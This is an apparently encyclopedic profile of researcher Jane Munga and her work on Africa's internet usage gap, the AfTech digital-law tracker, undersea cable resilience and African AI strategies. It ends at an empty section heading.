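# Jane Munga on African perspectives in AI governance and AI safety

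## Career and early work on the internet usage gap, 2022 to 2023

Jane Munga is a policy researcher who studies how African governments build, regulate and bargain over digital technology. She is a fellow in the Africa Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where she leads a database of African digital laws. She is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of her recent work is on AI governance, the rules and institutions for developing and using AI. Some of it relates to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

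Munga came to AI governance and AI safety through internet access. Most Africans are offline, and most AI services reach people over the internet. In *Africa's Digital Infrastructure Imperative*, Munga (2026) warned that connecting people must not lose priority as international policy debate moves to AI and "frontier technological risks". The argument behind that warning dates from 2022.

### From the Kenyan government to Carnegie

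Before joining Carnegie, Munga worked for the Kenyan government. She held advisory posts in the ministries of ICT (information and communications technology), education and the interior, according to the introduction to *Developing a vibrant tech ecosystem in Africa*, an undated University of Oxford interview with her. She was also an economic expert at the National Communications Secretariat, which advises the government on ICT policy. There she helped develop Kenya's Digital Economy Blueprint, a framework for expanding the digital economy.

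Munga has a doctorate in political science and government from the University of Alabama. Her Carnegie Endowment staff page, *Jane Munga*, also lists master's degrees in economics and management. Her public biographies give no dates for her government posts. By 2022 she was at Carnegie and, according to the conference profile *Dr. Jane Munga*, on the advisory board of the Swahilipot Hub Foundation, which supports young people in technology and the arts in Mombasa.

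### Coverage and use

Munga wrote *To Close Africa's Digital Divide, Policy Must Address the Usage Gap* (2022) a few weeks after the Mobile World Congress, the mobile industry's yearly fair in Barcelona. She began with an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, that 33 percent of Africans used the internet in 2021, which left 871 million people offline. Governments and donors had mostly responded by extending networks, which Munga thought was no longer enough. She based this view on a distinction that the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, draws in its statistics.

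The coverage gap is the share of people who live outside the reach of a mobile broadband signal, and the usage gap is the share who live within reach of one but do not use mobile internet. Both measures leave out fixed lines, which matters little where those are rare. In sub-Saharan Africa, the coverage gap fell from 51 percent of the population in 2014 to 19 percent in 2020, while the usage gap rose from 36 to 53 percent.

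Munga credited the fall in the coverage gap to investment in networks. Rwanda, for example, partnered with the South Korean company KT and reached over 97 percent 4G coverage by 2020. In her view, the rise in the usage gap meant that universal access policy needed rethinking.

If the coverage and usage gaps together came to 87 percent in 2014 and 72 percent in 2020, the share of people online more than doubled, from 13 to 28 percent, even as the usage gap widened. When an operator puts up a mast in a village, everyone there moves from the coverage gap to the usage gap until they buy a phone and data. Among people with a signal, the share who stayed offline fell from about 73 to 65 percent.

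A widening usage gap does not prove that adoption has stalled. Munga's argument has better support in another ratio from the same data, the share of offline people in the region who had a signal, which rose from about 41 percent in 2014 to about 74 percent in 2020. New masts would not help most people who were still offline, because they already had a signal.

### Why people with a signal stay offline

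Munga took her list of barriers to internet use from the GSMA. People may lack access to a network or to what they need to use one, such as electricity and formal identification. They may also lack skills, find little relevant content, worry about their safety online, or be unable to afford a device or data. Women, young people and rural residents in Africa were less likely to be online than their counterparts worldwide.

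She emphasized cost most. For the poorest fifth of Africans, the median price of a basic internet-enabled device was more than 120 percent of a month's income. A gigabyte of data also cost more in Sub-Saharan Africa than in any other region, relative to the size of its economy. In Kenya, penetration was 55 percent for smartphones and 68 percent for feature phones, which make calls and send texts but run few apps. Many Kenyans with a phone therefore could not use app-based services.

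Munga recommended that investment in networks continue alongside investment in cheaper devices and data, with the aim of an internet-enabled phone in every African household. She wanted governments to rewrite their universal access and broadband policies around affordability. The article is short and general, and she did not choose between handset tax cuts, subsidies and consumer credit, which have very different costs and beneficiaries. She made the same case to phone companies and policymakers in an episode of the podcast Afro-Catalyst, *Why Policymakers and the Private Sector Should Mind Africa's (Usage) Gap*.

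One objection is that the two gaps are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A person with a weak 3G signal and no electricity at home counts as part of the usage gap, yet she lacks infrastructure. In a paper for its 2025 development conference, ITU listed unreliable connections, high prices and digital illiteracy among the reasons Africans stay offline. It also found that 16 percent of the population had 3G but no 4G. Poor networks therefore cause some of the usage gap, and cheaper phones alone will not close it.

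### The figures since 2022

Munga returned to the usage gap in April 2026, writing that 36 percent of Africans use the internet while more than 80 percent live within reach of a broadband signal. That puts the usage gap at at least 44 percentage points and the coverage gap at under 20. Munga links the 36 percent to ITU's estimate for 2025 and the coverage figure to a report on Africa by the Broadband Commission, a body that ITU and UNESCO founded. Because the two figures come from different sources, the 44-point usage gap is only a rough minimum.

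The same calculation can be made from ITU's conference paper alone. According to the paper, mobile broadband covered 86 percent of Africans in 2024 and 38 percent were online, leaving a usage gap of 48 percentage points and a coverage gap of 14. The coverage gap in rural areas was 25 percent, so building masts still matters there.

ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) lists a world average of 74 percent, compared with 36 percent in its Africa region. The next-lowest region, the Arab States, stood at 70 percent. ITU counts Egypt, Algeria, Morocco and several other African countries among the Arab States, so the share for the whole continent is probably somewhat higher than 36 percent.

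Only a single revised series can show the trend in African internet use, because ITU revises its past estimates every year as new data arrive, as it noted in its November 2026 release (ITU, 2026). Munga cited 33 percent for 2021, three points below the 2025 figure, but her 2023 paper gave 40 percent for 2022, also from ITU. Revisions to the estimates probably explain this better than a sharp rise in 2022 followed by a decline. The same ITU release put internet use in low-income countries at 32 percent, compared with the previous year's figure of 23 percent, an increase that is hard to attribute to growth alone.

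GSMA's *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026) gives starker figures, with 28 percent of Africans connected, 63 percent in the usage gap and 9 percent in the coverage gap. allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) reported in late November that the association's Digital Africa Index put coverage at 92 percent and the usage gap at 64 percent. According to Camara's *Fracture numérique*, 66 percent of people elsewhere in the world used mobile internet at the end of 2025.

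The GSMA reports a lower share of people online than ITU does, largely because it counts only people who use mobile internet on their own devices. ITU also counts people who borrow a relative's phone or go to an internet café, whom the GSMA includes in the usage gap.

Munga's 2022 article covered sub-Saharan Africa. For that region alone, Benamara (2025) reported a GSMA usage gap of 65 percent in 2024, or about 790 million people. ITWeb reported that 25 percent of people there were online, which is below the 28 percent implied for 2020. The difference more plausibly comes from a change in how the GSMA counts than from a real decline.

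| Figures | Area | No signal (%) | Signal but not online (%) | Online (%) | Share of offline people who have a signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA for 2014, in Munga | Sub-Saharan Africa | 51 | 36 | 13 | 41 |
| GSMA for 2020, in Munga | Sub-Saharan Africa | 19 | 53 | 28 | 74 |
| GSMA for 2024, in Benamara and ITWeb | Sub-Saharan Africa | about 10 | 65 | 25 | about 87 |
| ITU for 2024 | Africa (ITU region) | 14 | 48 | 38 | 77 |
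| Munga, April 2026 | Africa | under 20 | at least 44 | 36 | at least 69 |
| GSMA, November 2026, in allAfrica | Africa | 8 | 64 | 28 | 89 |

Munga's central claim holds on both the GSMA's and ITU's figures. The GSMA represents companies that build networks, which benefit if the remaining problem is attributed to something else. ITU has no such stake, and by its figures too, about three-quarters of offline people have a signal.

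Later data also support her emphasis on handsets. In 2024, 24 percent of Africans owned a smartphone, compared with 56 percent of people worldwide, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, which drew on the GSMA's research arm.

### Rwanda as a test

Rwanda comes close to a natural test of the argument that coverage is not the main obstacle to internet use, because it has nearly eliminated the coverage gap. Nkindi's *Bridging Africa's Digital Usage Gap* reports coverage of roughly 96 percent of inhabited areas and cites the ICT ministry's figure of 38 percent internet use in mid-2025. If coverage of inhabited areas approximates coverage of people, about 58 percent of the population has a signal but does not use the internet. Use was 57 percent in towns and 19 percent in the countryside.

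The Rwandan case supports Munga's point about coverage, but it is less clear which of the other barriers matters most. Only 34 percent of Rwandan households had a smartphone, and for the poorest, a basic smartphone and a gigabyte of data could take up to 60 percent of monthly income, which is consistent with her emphasis on cost. In October 2023, however, Airtel Rwanda, the ICT ministry and the businessman Reed Hastings launched a 4G smartphone at $16.50 with a subsidized data plan. Nkindi argues that even a phone at that price leaves out people who cannot read comfortably, do not find services in their language or cannot keep paying for data. He has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells voice services for basic phones, but the objection is reasonable. Counting how many buyers of the $16.50 phone were new to the internet would do much to settle it.

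### Advice to Washington

In December 2022 the Biden administration launched the Digital Transformation with Africa initiative, pledging to invest more than $350 million and facilitate more than $450 million in financing. Nine US agencies and programs shared the work. In *How the United States Can Effectively Implement Its New Digital Transformation With Africa Initiative*, Munga (2023) recommended how they should use the money.

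Her first proposal, to narrow the digital divide, dealt mostly with networks. New undersea cables were bringing more capacity to African coasts, but the fiber that carries traffic inland was concentrated around big cities. She wanted US agencies to raise financing for rural fiber, like the 350-kilometer line that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was supporting in Liberia. She also wanted Africell, a mobile operator with $100 million in US financing for upgrades in four countries, to expand to places such as Burundi and Chad.

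Munga raised the usage gap when she called for affordable smartphones made in Africa. She and the researcher Ebele Monye calculated that a smartphone cost 45 percent of average monthly income in sub-Saharan Africa and 2 percent in North America. She asked the US Trade and Development Agency to pay for feasibility studies and said they should consider supply chains that cross several African countries.

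Local manufacturing is the weakest part of the plan. Munga acknowledges that Mara Phone, the best-known earlier attempt, had suspended operations in Rwanda and closed its South African business. A new factory has to match the prices of Chinese makers that already produce on an enormous scale. Making phones locally may create jobs and skills, but neither makes a phone cheaper, and a government that only wanted to get people online might do better to cut the price of imports. Munga was cautious enough to ask for studies before any factories were built.

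Munga's other proposals concerned business. She wanted more support for inventors outside the big cities, finance from lenders willing to take risks, and one US platform to replace scattered programs that Africans had trouble finding. She also urged trade officials to remove barriers that keep American digital services out of African markets. YouTube's paid subscriptions, for instance, were available in only three African countries. Chinese apps had filled such gaps. Boomplay, which comes preinstalled on phones from the Chinese maker Transsion, was the continent's most popular music streaming service. Even so, she advised Washington against presenting the initiative as a contest with China. She also wanted African professionals to help design and run the programs.

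In 2025, the Trump administration dismantled USAID, which was to lead the initiative's work on digital skills, entrepreneurship and public services. Munga had given the agency a role in two of her three proposals. USAID stopped running foreign aid programs on July 1, and the State Department took over those that survived. The US International Development Finance Corporation, which financed Africell, survived the cuts, so lending for networks could continue without the rest of the plan.

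### Phones, networks and digital sovereignty

Munga discussed the rivalry between the United States and China more fully in the Oxford interview. The interview probably came after the 2023 paper, because in it she describes a Kenyan smartphone plant as already launched, and the plant was still only planned in May 2023. She was concerned about dependence. Of 42 phone vendors with a share of the African market, 19 were Chinese and four were American. The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE had built more than 70 percent of the continent's ICT infrastructure.

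Such dependence exposes African buyers to disputes between their suppliers' governments. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's trade with American firms. Google could no longer put Gmail, Maps, YouTube or its app store on new Huawei phones, so African buyers, who had no part in the dispute, lost easy access to those services.

African governments have also had to take positions on how the internet should work. Ten backed "New IP", a 2019 Chinese proposal for a new set of internet protocols. Only three signed the American-led Declaration for the Future of the Internet, and one of those, Kenya, said its signature had been added before officials had decided. Munga saw African countries becoming more cautious and less united on such questions.

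Munga proposes an African digital industry, with phones from regional supply chains and software that local firms write for local needs. She connects this to digital sovereignty, which she describes as "building the technology and setting the rules that will shape its future". She argues that African governments should stop being passive recipients of others' plans.

There is good reason to worry about dependence, but local production might not end it. Huawei designed and built its own phones and still lost Google's services, because the United States controlled the software. A phone made in Kenya that runs Google's software would be open to the same kind of pressure. Locally written software would address the problem more directly, but promoting it is hard to reconcile with Munga's advice to Washington that American digital services should flow freely into African markets. Those services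 would compete with the African firms she hopes to see grow. A government that wants both has to decide which markets to leave open and which to reserve for local companies, and she offered no rule for choosing.

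## Tracking Africa's digital laws and data rules, 2024 to 2026

Munga's idea of digital sovereignty involves setting rules as well as building technology. African governments had written hundreds of such rules by 2024, but anyone who wanted to compare countries had to search each ministry's website separately. Munga's database at Carnegie, the Africa Technology Policy Tracker (AfTech), collects these rules in one place. Carnegie developed it with the African Telecommunications Union, the telecommunications agency of the 55-member African Union (AU).

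Munga (2024) presented the first results from AfTech in *The Africa Technology Policy Tracker*, and asked what rules existed, where the gaps were, and whether there was room to harmonize the rules across countries. AfTech is a good tool for answering the first two questions. The third is harder to answer, and Munga has since made her boldest claim about harmonization.

### How AfTech works

Carnegie's researchers find and classify documents that governments and the AU write. In *New Africa Tech Policy Insights on Nigeria, Rwanda, and Zambia*, a review for the development site ICTworks, Vota (2026) noted that the researchers include only officially adopted texts, which leaves out draft bills and ministerial circulars.

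Each document is a policy, a law or a regulation. Policies, which include strategies, are soft law, meaning they offer guidance but are not binding. Laws and regulations are binding, and regulations usually contain the technical details, such as the terms of a mobile operator's license.

The researchers also assign each document to one or more of four pillars:

- Infrastructure is whatever gets people online, from cables and data centers to radio spectrum. It has an "invisible" part, which covers systems that build public trust, such as data protection and cybersecurity.
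- Platforms are the software behind online services, including digital identity and payments.
- Skills are what people need to use and create digital tools.
- Innovation is support for firms that develop new products.

Finally, 25 tags mark narrower subjects such as broadband or e-commerce.

### Two readings, sixteen months apart

Munga has published two summaries of the whole database, in December 2024 and April 2026. The percentages for document types and the 2024 percentages for pillars are calculated from her counts.

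| | December 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 555 | 1,034 |
| Countries, besides the AU | 35 | 54 |
| Earliest document | 1988 | 1971 |
| Policies | 217 (39%) | 252 (24%) |
| Laws | 170 (31%) | 323 (31%) |
| Regulations | 168 (30%) | 459 (44%) |
| Touching infrastructure | 500 (90%) | 90% |
| Touching platforms | 246 (44%) | 40% |
| Touching skills | 105 (19%) | 13% |
| Touching innovation | 101 (18%) | 13% |

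Most of the change in the table comes from wider collection, so it does not show that African governments moved from strategies to regulation. In November 2026 the online table in the Carnegie Endowment's *Africa Technology Policy Tracker* had about 1,000 entries, of which 52 dated from 2024 and 34 from 2025 or 2026. The database grew by 479 documents between the two readings. Even if all 86 of these were missing in December 2024, they would account for less than a fifth of the growth.

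Togo, for example, was outside the top ten in December 2024, so it had at most 14 documents, the number for tenth-placed Namibia. The online table now has about 50 from Togo, including 40 regulations from 2020 to 2023. Counts for countries that Carnegie had already covered well grew little or fell. By May 2026, according to Vota, Rwanda had gone from 63 documents to 59 and Nigeria from 61 to 60. The Gambia had 59 in the first reading and has about 40 in the online table, so the researchers seem to have removed or merged entries as well as adding them.

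The new material also changed one of Munga's findings. In 2024 she wrote that most documents touched more than one pillar, which she took as a sign that governments wanted cross-cutting frameworks. By April 2026, 57 percent of documents concerned only infrastructure. Carnegie had added many narrow telecom rules, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that governments lost interest in cross-cutting frameworks.

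The count of AI documents shows the same effect within a single year. In December 2024, Munga counted four AI documents for 2024, three from the AU and one from Nigeria. *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape* (Munga and Quansah, 2025) lists six for the same year: the AU's continental strategy and national documents from Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia. The later count added four countries and left out two AU documents, probably because it treated white papers separately. Without those two documents, the December total would have been two, so the comparable count tripled even though less than four weeks of 2024 remained when Munga made the first count. The dates are also uncertain, as the online table lists no Nigerian AI document for 2024 but lists one for 2025, which may be a later version of the same strategy.

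New laws take time to reach the database, so none of this means that lawmaking has slowed. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reported in August that Liberia's president had signed a Cybercrime Act and a Data Protection Act, but neither was in the online table in November. AfTech is therefore more reliable for finding out what African law contains than for measuring how fast it is growing.

Some patterns look reliable. Infrastructure had a 90 percent share in both readings, even though the collection nearly doubled. In the online table, 107 of the 125 documents on skills are policies, which suggests that governments plan for digital skills but seldom legislate on them.

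### Three phases and the turn to data

Munga divided three decades of infrastructure policy into three phases. From 1995 to 2005, governments concentrated on basic connections. Their policies covered universal access and service quality, along with older systems such as broadcasting and the post. From 2006 to 2015, they paid more attention to trust, through cybersecurity and data protection, and to what an online economy needs, such as digital identity and payments. From 2016 to 2025, data became a central concern, and AI, data centers and cloud services began to appear in policy.

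In Munga's account, new demands add to old ones. The online table supports this, as it shows that Mozambique issued four regulations on postal services in 2024, long after the phase to which she assigns the post. Governments therefore have a growing list of things to pay for, while the usage gap remains.

The ten-year phases are used for convenience, and the tags are rough. A Gambian regulation from 2013 is tagged for AI, drones and smart cities, which seems unlikely for that date. Outsiders also cannot reproduce Munga's ranking of the top ten subjects for 2021 to 2025, because it includes "data" and "data centers and cloud services", neither of which is among the more than 30 tags in the online table.

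Her main conclusion for investors, based on that ranking, is that infrastructure and data governance (the rules on who may collect, store, move and use data) are "no longer separable". Part of this result comes from how AfTech sorts documents, which would make the two subjects overlap in the database whatever governments did. AfTech places data protection in the invisible part of its infrastructure pillar, so a data protection law counts as infrastructure even if it has nothing in it about cables or servers. One Somali law from 2023, for example, is listed under infrastructure with data protection as its only tag.

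The practical argument is stronger and does not depend on the database. Suppose a company builds a data center in one country to serve four others. If two of them require their citizens' records to stay within their borders, the company loses those customers, however good its power supply and fiber. Munga advises investors to align projects with local data rules and warns that a mismatch could cause friction or even failure. An example of a project that failed for this reason would have shown how large the risk is, but she gives none.

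### Common subjects, different rules

Munga also argues that Africa's digital policy is "more integrated than it appears", although in the same brief she calls the continent's policy architecture deeply fragmented, with 55 separate regimes. She says that studies of individual countries miss narratives that become visible in the aggregate. Governments across the continent have taken up similar subjects in a similar order. This is particularly relevant to the African Continental Free Trade Area, the trade agreement under which governments hope to create a single digital market.

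But a single market needs compatible rules, and two countries can both regulate digital infrastructure in incompatible ways. For example, *Beneath the Waves* (Munga, 2025) compares the fees for licensing an undersea cable in neighboring Kenya and Tanzania. Kenya charges about $115,000, plus an upfront operating fee of up to $30,000. Tanzania charges $10,000, plus $400,000 for the first fifteen years.

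Cybersecurity laws differ in more serious ways. Zambia replaced its 2021 law with two acts in 2025. Civil society groups cited by Vota found that the acts put the national cybersecurity agency under the president's direct control and allow interception orders without a hearing for the person affected. In April 2025 the US Embassy issued a surveillance advisory to Americans in Zambia. AfTech gives these acts the same label as a law that mainly protects users. The tracker also gives a rule on SIM cards the same weight as a national AI strategy, and it does not measure enforcement.

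The Atlantic Council's *Emerging technology policies and democracy in Africa* (2025), which covers South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia, likewise found wide variation in both progress and regulatory methods. A fair test of integration would compare the wording of one provision, such as the conditions for sending personal data abroad, across every country that has one. AfTech makes such a study much easier because it has already located the texts.

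### The Malabo Convention and the AU Data Policy Framework

African governments have already tried to agree on common rules. The AU adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection (the Malabo Convention) in June 2014. It covers electronic transactions, data protection and cybercrime, and Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention* notes that it requires members to set up data protection authorities. Mauritania supplied the fifteenth ratification in May 2023, as Data Protection Africa reported, and the convention took effect that June, nine years after its adoption.

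Membership has grown slowly since. An African Union (2024) status list showed 16 ratifications in July 2024, and Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) gave the same number in October 2025. The Youth Democracy Cohort's campaign page *The Malabo Convention* gives 20 as of 2026, but no AU list confirms that. Kenya had not signed by July 2024, and *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026) reported in September that campaigners there were still pressing for ratification.

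By contrast, more than 40 African countries have national data protection laws, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI in Africa* (2025). Having many digital laws at home evidently does not lead a government to accept common rules. Of the ten countries with the most documents in AfTech's first reading, only Rwanda, Senegal, Mauritius and Namibia were on the AU's list of ratifications. Nigeria, South Africa and the Gambia had signed without ratifying, while Kenya, Egypt and Uganda had done neither.

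Chatham House blames the treaty's design. The treaty covers three subjects together, whereas most countries have separate laws for cybersecurity and data protection. National laws also differ in how they define cybercrime and in their standards for evidence and interception. Ratification would not remove these differences by itself, since the treaty has no way to monitor whether members comply. Zambia ratified it in 2020, five years before passing the two acts.

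Enforcement also depends on money and staff. Senegal has been a member since 2016, yet allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reported in September that Abdoulaye Tall, chair of the National Assembly's law committee, was calling for more resources for Africa's data protection authorities. In allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), the analyst Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu argued that the continent's main weakness is its lack of readiness. He cited INTERPOL figures showing that reported cybercrime losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million.

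The AU Data Policy Framework of 2022 takes a softer approach. It is guidance that governments can adapt to their own laws, not a treaty they ratify, so its progress can't be measured by counting ratifications. In April 2025 Carnegie and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, held a ministerial dialogue on AI in Kigali. Munga and Quansah reported that participants urged AU members to adopt the framework to help settle how to classify data, when it must stay in the country and how it may cross borders. This appeal came three years after the framework appeared, so many governments had presumably not acted on it.

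### Undersea cables

Fragmented rules have physical consequences for undersea cables, which carry more than 99 percent of the data that crosses oceans. About 600 such cables exist worldwide, and 77 reach Africa. Munga's *Beneath the Waves*, published in April 2025, examines what happens when these cables break.

In March 2024, faults in four cables off West Africa, which Munga attributes to seismic activity, cut internet connections in ten countries. Two months later, breaks in the EASSy and Seacom cables disrupted connections in East Africa. That February, missiles had struck a commercial ship in the Red Sea, and its crew had dropped anchor and abandoned ship. The ship drifted for nearly two weeks before it sank, and reports of damaged cables in the area followed. Attacks are rare in Africa. Worldwide, fishing, anchoring and other accidents cause 70 to 80 percent of the 150 to 200 cable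 faults each year, mostly in shallow water.

Munga found several weaknesses:

- Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, the Gambia, Liberia and Mauritania each have only one cable.
- Even countries with several tend to bring them ashore in one place, as Kenya does in Mombasa.
- Only three repair ships serve the continent, and just one has its base on the African coast. After the March 2024 breaks, the first ship took three weeks to arrive.
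- The 38 coastal states each regulate cables separately and often concentrate on license fees, which can discourage the investment they need.

Munga cites a press estimate that Nigeria lost more than $590 million in four days in March 2024. Repairing all four cables cost an estimated $8 million. This is a job for governments partly because a cable owner pays for the repair but bears little of the loss to everyone else, so it has too little reason to pay for spare capacity.

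Her first set of recommendations would add that capacity. She wants more varied routes, more connections between cables, landing stations in different places, satellites as a backup, and more land links across borders. The West African outage is good evidence for the land links, because Ghana and Benin restored some traffic through Togo, where the Equiano cable was still working. The routes cables take matter more than the number of cables, because one seabed event can break several that lie close together.

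Munga's second set of proposals concerns governance. Each coastal state should have clear procedures for repairs and a single office where companies report faults. Governments should keep fishing and other activities away from cables and legally protect them as critical infrastructure. Munga also asks the AU to lead work on a common legal framework and convene a group of experts. None of her proposals would directly add a repair ship, although the three-week wait was among the most damaging facts she found.

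The Malabo Convention's history suggests that the common framework for cables could take a decade if it needed a new treaty. Agreements among neighbors look quicker, and Nigeria has already promoted joint protection of infrastructure through the West African regulators' assembly. Munga is now also a member of the International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience. ITU and the International Cable Protection Committee launched the body in November 2024, with Nigeria's communications minister, Bosun Tijani, as a co-chair.

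## African AI strategies and cooperation among developing countries, 2024 to 2026

African governments have dealt with AI mostly through soft law, in the form of strategies and policies. Munga's research on these documents starts from the AU Continental AI Strategy, which the AU's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024.

### What the AU wants from governments

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) runs from 2025 to 2030 and covers fifteen areas of action, from start-ups to technical standards. The AU wants each member to write a national AI strategy, train specialists and raise domestic funding for AI. It recommends that governments enforce existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, and amend them where AI creates new harms. Governments should then look for gaps, such as the approval of AI systems as medical devices.

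The AU also makes requests that are harder to meet, calling for independent institutions to oversee AI and offer redress, and for public registers of the AI systems in use in each country. It plans an annual conference on safety and a center of excellence to study risks to democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. It schedules governance frameworks and national strategies for 2025 and 2026, a review for 2027 and the core projects from 2028.

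Munga and Quansah describe the strategy as Africa's "anchor" AI document because it gives all AU members a single vision. In their reading, its fifteen recommendations treat AI mainly as a tool for development, especially in health, education and agriculture.

### Fifteen national documents

In a September 2025 study, Munga and Quansah used AfTech to count the AI documents published by national governments. Fifteen governments had published one, twelve of them a strategy and three a policy. Two more documents covered the continent, the AU strategy and a blueprint from Smart Africa. In theory, a strategy is a road map and a policy sets more specific principles, but Munga and Quansah found little difference in practice.

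Agriculture, government services and health were the most common priority sectors. In choosing priorities, Egypt considered whether a technology was mature, would benefit society and would repay the investment. Kenya picked uses that fit its existing economic program.

Munga and Quansah also compared AI enablers, the inputs a country needs to build and use AI. Governance and talent appeared in every country's plans, followed by data, research and innovation, and digital infrastructure. They concluded that African governments had made "tangible progress" on AI governance and now had to put their plans into practice.

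The study measures what governments wrote, which may differ from what they fund. It also covers a minority of countries, and the number with AI strategies or policies has grown slowly. *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (Munga, 2026) reports that AfTech had found sixteen by June 2026. The true number may be higher because AfTech's count lags.

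Munga and Quansah write in the study that AI could add $2.9 billion to $4.8 billion to Africa's economy by 2030, but the lower figure should be in trillions. GSMA's *AI for Africa* (2024) and a 2024 summary by the consultancy Genesis Analytics on the website of the Global Center on AI Governance both give $2.9 trillion. The summary does not include a figure of $4.8 billion or $4.8 trillion.

Even the corrected number generously assumes that Africa's share of the value of AI will match its 2.5 percent share of the world economy. Genesis applied that share to a worldwide value of $16.5 trillion a year, which gives Africa about $0.41 trillion a year, or $2.9 trillion over the seven years from 2024 to 2030. But Genesis also found severe shortages of data, skills and computing power in Africa, which make a proportionate share unlikely so soon. The African Development Bank has since estimated a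 gain of $1 trillion by 2035, according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025).

### What participants said in Kigali

The second half of the study reports on the Kigali ministerial dialogue, which took place alongside the Global AI Summit on Africa. Munga and Quansah quote speakers without naming them, so readers cannot tell which governments held which views.

Participants spoke most forcefully about sovereignty. They objected that Africa imports most of its AI and that other regions had shaped the global debate without it. One wanted the creation and governance of AI "recast as a matter of sovereignty". The study describes sovereign AI as local models that run on local computing power and data. Another participant suggested that instead of trying to catch up, Africa could set its own goals, such as models that serve African languages better than imported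 ones or that need less energy.

Participants wanted national policies to follow the AU strategy, to prevent duplication and give the continent a stronger voice abroad. They warned against "copy-pasting" policies that did not suit local conditions. On safety, they called for subsidiary legislation and for AU standards on responsible and transparent AI. They also wanted governance that balanced protection against innovation.

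Munga and Quansah write that the dialogue supported their findings from the documents. This is weak confirmation, because policymakers also write the national strategies. Some of the participants' wishes also conflict. If every country built its own computing centers and models, this would create much of the duplication that harmonization is supposed to prevent. Regional centers would cost less, but each government would depend on its neighbors.

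### The $60 billion fund

The summit's main public result was the Africa Declaration on AI. Munga and Quansah report that 49 African countries endorsed it, but the text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52, along with the AU and Smart Africa, which matches the 54 signatories reported by The Star (2025). The declaration makes commitments on talent, data, computing infrastructure, markets, investment, governance and institutional cooperation. The signatories also endorsed a scientific panel and an Africa AI Council led by Smart Africa's steering committee.

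The largest promise was a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. In September 2025 Munga and Quansah noted that no details had emerged. Ten months later, Munga (2026) wrote in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* that the fund was "yet to take off".

Other financing plans have appeared since. In October, the African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme were starting to deliver a separate program, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery* (Whitehead, 2026). In November, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund, which he hoped would anchor a wider $50 billion, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). Several funds could reach more projects than one,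 but they may compete for the same donors.

It is unclear why the fund needs to be so large. Munga and Quansah cite an estimate that a little over $7 billion, less than an eighth of the promised sum, would fix Africa's shortages of data, computing power and skills. But AI also needs electricity and networks, and Munga cites the African Development Bank's estimate that Africa falls $68 billion to $100 billion short on infrastructure finance every year. The whole fund would not cover one year's shortfall. A smaller fund with a specific purpose, such as regional computing centers, might be easier to start.

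Funding is another difficulty. The AU strategy calls for African governments and companies to provide most of the investment in order to keep AI capabilities sovereign, but it describes current financing from the African private sector as insignificant.

### Whether a strategy can govern

Munga treats strategies as an early form of AI governance. In *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025), Kinfe Yilma, a law scholar at the University of Leeds, asks whether strategies govern at all. He sees a strategy as a long-term plan that usually creates no institutions and needs legislation to take effect. The European Union, for example, published AI strategies in 2018 and followed them with its AI Act in 2024.

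Yilma doubts that the AU had a similar path in mind. When ministers met to adopt the strategy, Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, said it would serve as an "advocacy" instrument in negotiations over the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. Yilma infers that its main purpose was to give Africa a common position in those talks. He also thinks officials produced most of the text in a rush between April and July 2024.

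The strategy is consistent with both views. The AU proposes an ethics board and an advisory board, which suggests that it wants to govern AI, but it sets out no clear route to a treaty or national AI laws. It also refers governments to European, Canadian and British rules as examples of good practice, although Yilma points out that Canada had not enacted its bill and Britain had not formally introduced an AI regulation.

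This criticism suggests another explanation for the similarity of national strategies. In June 2026 Munga wrote that their common priorities signaled a "growing and specific demand" for AI, but governments that borrow from the same foreign models would also produce similar documents. The AU strategy cannot be the only cause of the similarity, because by its own count six countries already had strategies, and Ethiopia's policy dates from the month before. Budgets would be better evidence of demand, because a government can easily copy a list of priorities.

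By July 2026 Munga saw African governments beginning to move toward hard law. Her example was Nigeria, which was drafting a law to make AI safe and ethical while promoting growth and protecting rights. In 2025 Yilma had found only two such efforts, in Morocco and Ethiopia. Morocco's bill would create a regulator. Yilma notes that no national AI strategy came before the bill, so hard law does not always develop from soft law.

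Ethiopia's draft follows the EU in banning some AI systems and regulating others according to risk. It would give regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute, which already has a mandate to develop and sell AI products. The institute could then be regulating its own competitors, a conflict of interest that a separate regulator would avoid.

Three bills are not yet a continental trend, but Munga and Quansah point out that countries without an AI law still have data protection and cybersecurity laws that apply to AI. Yilma and Wodajo describe a case study from the same journal issue, in which Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska examined the biometric identity project Worldcoin in Kenya. The three researchers found several breaches of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act and problems in enforcing it. A new AI law could face the same enforcement problems.

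### Why earlier South-South projects gave uneven results

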